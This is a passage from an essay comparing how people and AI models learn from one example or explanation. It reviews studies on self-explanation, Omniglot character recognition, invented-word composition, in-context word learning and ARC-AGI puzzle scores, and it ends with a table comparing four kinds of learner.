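That comparison can't show that explaining caused the difference, since stronger students might explain more anyway. Chi and her colleagues asked 14 eighth-grade students to explain to themselves each sentence of a text about blood circulation in *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding* (1994). Ten others read the text twice without being asked to explain it. Test scores rose by 32 percentage points in the first group and 22 in the second. All the students who explained the most ended up with a correct picture of how blood circulates, while many of the others did not.

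Students read, for example, that a wall called the septum divides the heart in two, and that one side pumps blood to the lungs and the other to the rest of the body. The text didn't include the septum's purpose, but a student could connect these two facts and work out that the septum keeps blood that has collected oxygen from mixing with blood that hasn't. A student who makes this inference can then predict what a hole in the septum would do.

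The study had only 24 students, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, and the extra time spent explaining every sentence might itself have helped. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a later meta-analysis of 64 reports, found an average benefit of 0.55 standard deviations, which makes the basic result more convincing.

Self-explanation can also help learners notice what they don't understand. Participants in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments discovered the gaps in their knowledge of zippers only when they had to write out the steps. A student who tries to say what the septum is for discovers such gaps while she can still consult the text. But self-explanations can also be wrong. A child who reconciles a round earth with flat ground by putting people inside the ball is also making inferences beyond what the teacher said.

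### Which concepts one explanation can convey

A single explanation works best when it combines ideas the learner already has, as the morvet sentence does for most adults. The same is true of the three-rule tasks, where each part is familiar and only the arrangement is new. People need even less information to learn about lorches, because they already expect members of a species to look alike.

Understanding that the earth is round takes longer because the new fact conflicts with an idea that supports many others. A child who accepts that people live on the underside also has to think of "down" as "towards the centre of the earth" rather than as one fixed direction. The sentence "The earth is round" doesn't include this meaning of "down". Natural selection poses a similar problem for someone who thinks animals develop whatever features they need. That person has to reason about which members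 of a varied population survive and breed, instead of imagining one typical animal that changes.

A well-built explanation can sometimes teach young children an idea well enough for them to apply it to a new case. In *Young Children Can Be Taught Basic Natural Selection Using a Picture-Storybook Intervention* (2014), Kelemen, Emmons and colleagues read children aged five to eight a ten-page story about pilosas, invented animals that ate insects with their trunks. When the insects moved into deep, narrow tunnels, pilosas with thin trunks could still reach them and had more young, so thin trunks became common. Many of the children could then explain how a different invented animal had changed, and they still did well three months later.

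The story taught only a simple version of the theory, about one feature at a time, and it took several pages and a series of questions. It worked by leading the children through steps they could already follow: animals need food, hungry animals have fewer young, and the young resemble their parents. The children were also young enough that they may not yet have had firm competing ideas about why animals have the features they do. Whether a concept needs a new framework therefore depends partly on the learner and partly on whether the person explaining it can build on ideas the learner already accepts.

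## People and models tested on the same one-shot tasks

Networks use earlier learning when given a new example, as did the children who heard the pilosa story. Several research groups have given people and machines the same material, which makes it easier to compare what each can do with one example and how much preparation that took.

### One handwritten character

In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) tested 40 people using Omniglot, their collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. Each person saw one unfamiliar character and looked for another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People chose wrongly 4.5 percent of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 95 percent of the time.

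The researchers also wrote a program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), that treats a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. If ψ is the character's plan of strokes, θ₁ to θ_M are M separate drawings of it, and I₁ to I_M are the resulting images, their joint probability is

P(ψ) × ∏ P(θₘ | ψ) × P(Iₘ | θₘ)

The first factor measures how plausible the plan is, given the strokes in other alphabets. The second allows for differences between people's drawings, and the third allows for variation in how the ink lands on the page. BPL finds the most likely plans for drawing the example, then picks the test image that those plans explain best.

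The table gives error rates in percent after practice on 30 other alphabets and on two different sets of five.

| Learner | 30 alphabets | Five alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.3 and 4.0 |
| Standard image network | 13.5 | 24.0 and 22.3 |
| Prototypical network | 13.7 | 30.8 and 29.3 |

The prototypical network, which is trained on many small one-shot tests, comes from a follow-up by the same researchers. Neither network changed its weights for the new character. Each compared images using features it had already learned, which is closer to in-context learning than to training. BPL also did not change its general knowledge, but it built a new plan for each character.

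People and BPL then drew new examples of a character they had seen once. Judges trying to spot the machine's drawings were right 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, and 59 percent of the time when they watched films of the strokes being made. BPL had an advantage on these tasks because it had learned from recordings of pen strokes and its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes.

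The gap in recognition has since narrowed, partly because the test got easier. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, report that many researchers switched to choosing among characters from different alphabets and added rotated characters to the practice set. On that version, the prototypical network had an error rate of 4.0 percent. MAML, which unlike the prototypical network adjusts its weights with a few gradient steps on the new examples, had an error rate of 4.2 percent. One network reached 1.5 percent even when the characters all came from a single alphabet, but it had practised on rotated and distorted characters. By 2019, no network had attempted all five Omniglot tasks, which include inventing new characters. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) still described the original recognition test as a challenge for networks without such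 heavy additions to the practice set.

### Combining invented words

Lake, Linzen and Baroni (2019), in *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions*, taught people a tiny language whose sentences stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Dax fep" means three reds, "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green, and "dax kiki lug" means blue, red, because "kiki" swaps the two sides. After two examples each of "fep", "blicket" and "kiki", people applied them correctly to new words 84.3 percent of the time. On longer combinations, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", they were right 76.0 percent of the time. These figures exclude people who failed attention checks or didn't learn the examples. With everyone included, overall accuracy was 72.0 percent.

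Networks that started from random weights and trained on the 14 examples about 700 times got at most 2.5 percent of the new instructions right. But the people had a very different task, since they already knew a language and could see the examples on the screen throughout. The networks had no earlier training on language and had to store everything in their weights. *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* (2019) soon reported a different trained network that beat people on part of the task.

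Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave a network the same advantage that people had by putting the examples in its context and freezing its weights. The network answered 82.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 80.7 percent for people. The human results almost certainly come from the same participants as in 2019, because the error rates match so closely, and so aren't a second test of people.

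The closeness of the two scores is also less impressive because the researchers included humanlike mistakes in the network's training, at about the rate people made them. The network's best version got every question right when it gave its most probable answer instead of a random sample, which is a better sign of what it could do.

That ability depended on a lot of practice with similar problems. The network went through 100,000 sets of examples, nearly all with different rules, 50 times each, whereas the people spent an average of 23 minutes on the experiment. On another test, a version of the network that had seen "jump" used only by itself got 0.22 percent of instructions such as "jump around right twice" wrong, compared with 99.27 percent for the same design without the special practice. But the practised network got every answer wrong when it had to be longer than any in its training.

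Some evidence suggests that people do such tasks in a way that resembles in-context learning. People learn certain rules better when similar examples are grouped together, and according to *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans*, networks that learn in context do too. But when a network learns by changing its weights, mixing old and new examples is usually safer, as McClelland showed with the penguin example.

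### Using a new word in a new sentence

*Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ordinary words replaced with a placeholder. A model read four sentences for each of four hidden words, then had to choose which word belonged in a new sentence. The paper's method, Minnow, first trains a model to write another sentence for each of thousands of such words. The weights stay fixed during the test.

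One model trained only on speech to children got 72 percent right, and another trained on a more varied collection got 77 percent. Llama 3 8B, which was trained on vastly more text, scored 71 and 78 percent on the same two tests. Guessing would give 25 percent. The main experiments had no human group, so they don't show how models trained on a child's supply of words perform relative to children.

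Minnow also improved Llama 3 itself. Llama saw one sentence for each of two new words, then had to tell, for example, which was the noun and which was the verb in unrelated sentences. Minnow raised its accuracy from 64 to 83 percent. Wang and colleagues trained only the vectors for two special tokens, the placeholder and a separator, so Llama must already have had most of the ability, which makes this another case of elicitation. In one test sentence, a collector inspected an antique watch and called it a "swiz", to the seller's disappointment. With that word hidden, the improved model defined it as something "not genuine or authentic", but missed that a swiz is a deliberate trick.

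Chat models do well on the wug test, in which someone hears an invented word and has to produce another form of it, such as "wugs" from "wug". *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) compared people and models in four languages. In English, people averaged 84.8 percent and the model Mistral scored 100 percent. In Spanish, people averaged 95.6 percent and four models scored 100 percent, but in Greek and Catalan the models were generally no better than people. As the paper's title suggests, a model's accuracy in a language may depend more on how much text exists in that language than on how complex its grammar is. The models had the new word in their context, so they didn't need to store anything.

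Wilson and Frank (2026), in *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, found that people did clearly better than models that learned by updating their weights. In one experiment with the invented verb "blorked", only white things could blork and only red things could be blorked. Forty people learned this from active sentences by dragging nouns into blanks and getting feedback. They were then about as accurate on passive sentences as on active ones, although they had never seen the verb in a passive sentence such as "The ___ has always been blorked by the ___".

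The researchers fine-tuned six kinds of language model on the active sentences until the models stopped improving. All six did worse on passive sentences. When the verb linked people with drinks, and so resembled "drink" or "sip", some of the models had no trouble. A model may therefore handle a new verb mainly by treating it like a verb it has already learned.

The passive puts the two nouns in the opposite order, which recalls the reversal curse. But the training included sentences such as "It is the ___ that the ___ has always blorked", where the object comes first, so word order alone can't explain the result. It is less clear how far the finding extends, because the largest model had 2.8 billion weights and Wilson and Frank didn't try putting the active sentences in a model's context. They also excluded 38 of 118 people, mostly for not learning the active sentences well enough, so the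 study shows what people can do after learning a verb through repeated practice, rather than after seeing it once.

### Puzzles that give only a few examples

ARC-AGI-2 is a test made up of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after an unstated change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People averaged 60 percent when the test launched in 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organization that runs the test, adds that two to ten untrained people tried each puzzle and at least two solved it.

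In December 2025, the best score ARC Prize had verified for a commercial model was 37.6 percent, by Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent by July 2026, about level with the best earlier results. These models can infer a rule from a few examples, at least in puzzles of this kind. Their scores are only roughly comparable with people's, because the human testers had no training and developers can prepare their models on the published practice puzzles.

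These scores don't measure whether the model retains the rule, because the examples are in its context. If someone showed the model only the final grid the next day, it would have no record of the rule.

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in which models discover the rules of small games by playing them, show this dependence on context clearly. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. No leading model had got past the first level in the official setup. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's weights were the same both times,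 but the amount of its earlier work available to it differed.

Some small systems learn the puzzles in their weights. In the blog post *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network from scratch on the puzzles' own examples. It solved 44 percent of ARC-AGI-1, an older and easier set, and 7 percent of ARC-AGI-2. This evidence is informal, and because the network had no earlier training, we can't tell from its low score on ARC-AGI-2 whether the weights are a worse place to learn a rule.

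### The learning behind one example

Children hear roughly 3 to 12 million words a year, according to an estimate that Wang and colleagues cite in the Minnow paper. At that rate, a 20-year-old has heard between 60 and 240 million words. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words if a token averages three-quarters of a word. That is roughly 45,000 to 180,000 times as many words as the 20-year-old has heard.

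*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* argued in 2016 that people "learn a lot more from a lot less". This is hard to dispute if we count only words, because a model that can use "swiz" after one sentence has usually already read more than any person could in thousands of lifetimes.

The BabyLM Challenge tests how much of that reading is necessary. The challenge's two main tracks limit training text to 10 million and 100 million words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026). Models can learn a surprising amount of grammar from this much text. Wilson and Frank describe work by Leong and Linzen in which models trained on 100 million words of web text could distinguish verbs that work well in the passive from those that don't. The 77 percent score for Minnow came from a model trained on BabyLM's 10-million-word collection.

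So a model doesn't need trillions of words to learn some grammar or to use a new word from context. But limiting the number of words doesn't make its experience equal to a child's. Models can go through the same text many times, and Minnow adds a kind of practice that no child gets. These tests measure whether a model has learned a language from millions of words or can use a word still in its context, not whether it would later remember a single sentence.

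The opposing argument is that word counts are the wrong comparison, because a child who hears "dog" can also see, hear and touch the animal, and can ask what it is. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) also contrasts human learning, which is grounded in experience, with learning from text alone. A child also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, whereas a network usually starts from random weights. On this view, a model learns from its trillions of words some things that a child inherits or picks up by looking around. Wilson and Frank suggest that part of people's ability to use "blorked" in the passive may be innate, but they tested only adults who had used English for decades.

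When Lake, Linzen and Baroni told people that the invented word "dax" meant red and asked what "zup" meant, 20 of 22 chose something other than red. This preference for giving each word its own meaning helps people learn quickly, and children share it. It is hard to tell whether evolution supplied it or children learn it from the first words they hear. Lake and Baroni's network acquired it through practice, which shows that it can be learned, although that practice included people's answers.

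Memory makes the comparison unequal in the other direction. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) warns that language models may have far better short-term and long-term memory than people. A model can refer back to every word in its context, whereas a person may forget the start of a long explanation before reaching the end. Leaving the examples on the screen, as in the task with coloured circles, removes much of that difference.

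I think both arguments are right about different questions. People need far fewer words than networks do to become good learners of language, even if nobody knows how to count the rest of their experience. But a person's quick grasp of one explanation rests on years of learning, so comparing it with how an untrained network learns isn't fair.

### One explanation, four kinds of learner

None of these experiments gave the same explanation to all four subjects (a person, a model with the text in its context, a model trained on it once and an edited model). The table therefore combines results from different tasks, and its ratings are rough judgements rather than scores on a common scale. "Untested" means no study described so far measured it directly.

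| Learner | Retention | Reach | Selectivity | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person after one explanation | Partial: about half of the children had learned something about "chromium" a week later | Good when the parts are familiar, poor when the idea conflicts with earlier beliefs | Mostly untested: new instructions can trigger actions where they don't belong | Varies from minutes to months, and often depends on reminders |
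| Model with the text in context | Strong while the text is there | Strong in capable models, including on reversed questions | Fairly good: much weaker link between surprising words and priming than in training | None once the text is gone, unless software supplies it again |
| Model trained once on the text | Weak: a small rise in probability in pretraining, larger in fine-tuning | Weak: smaller rises for paraphrases and combined facts | Untested after one exposure: priming appeared after three | Usually fades, though single copies of some test questions had a lasting effect |
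| Edited model | Strong on short prompts, weaker when the model writes the whole answer | Weak on consequences and linked questions | Mixed: similar subjects often survive, other facts about the same subject often don't | Poor after many more edits with most methods; untested after ordinary further training |
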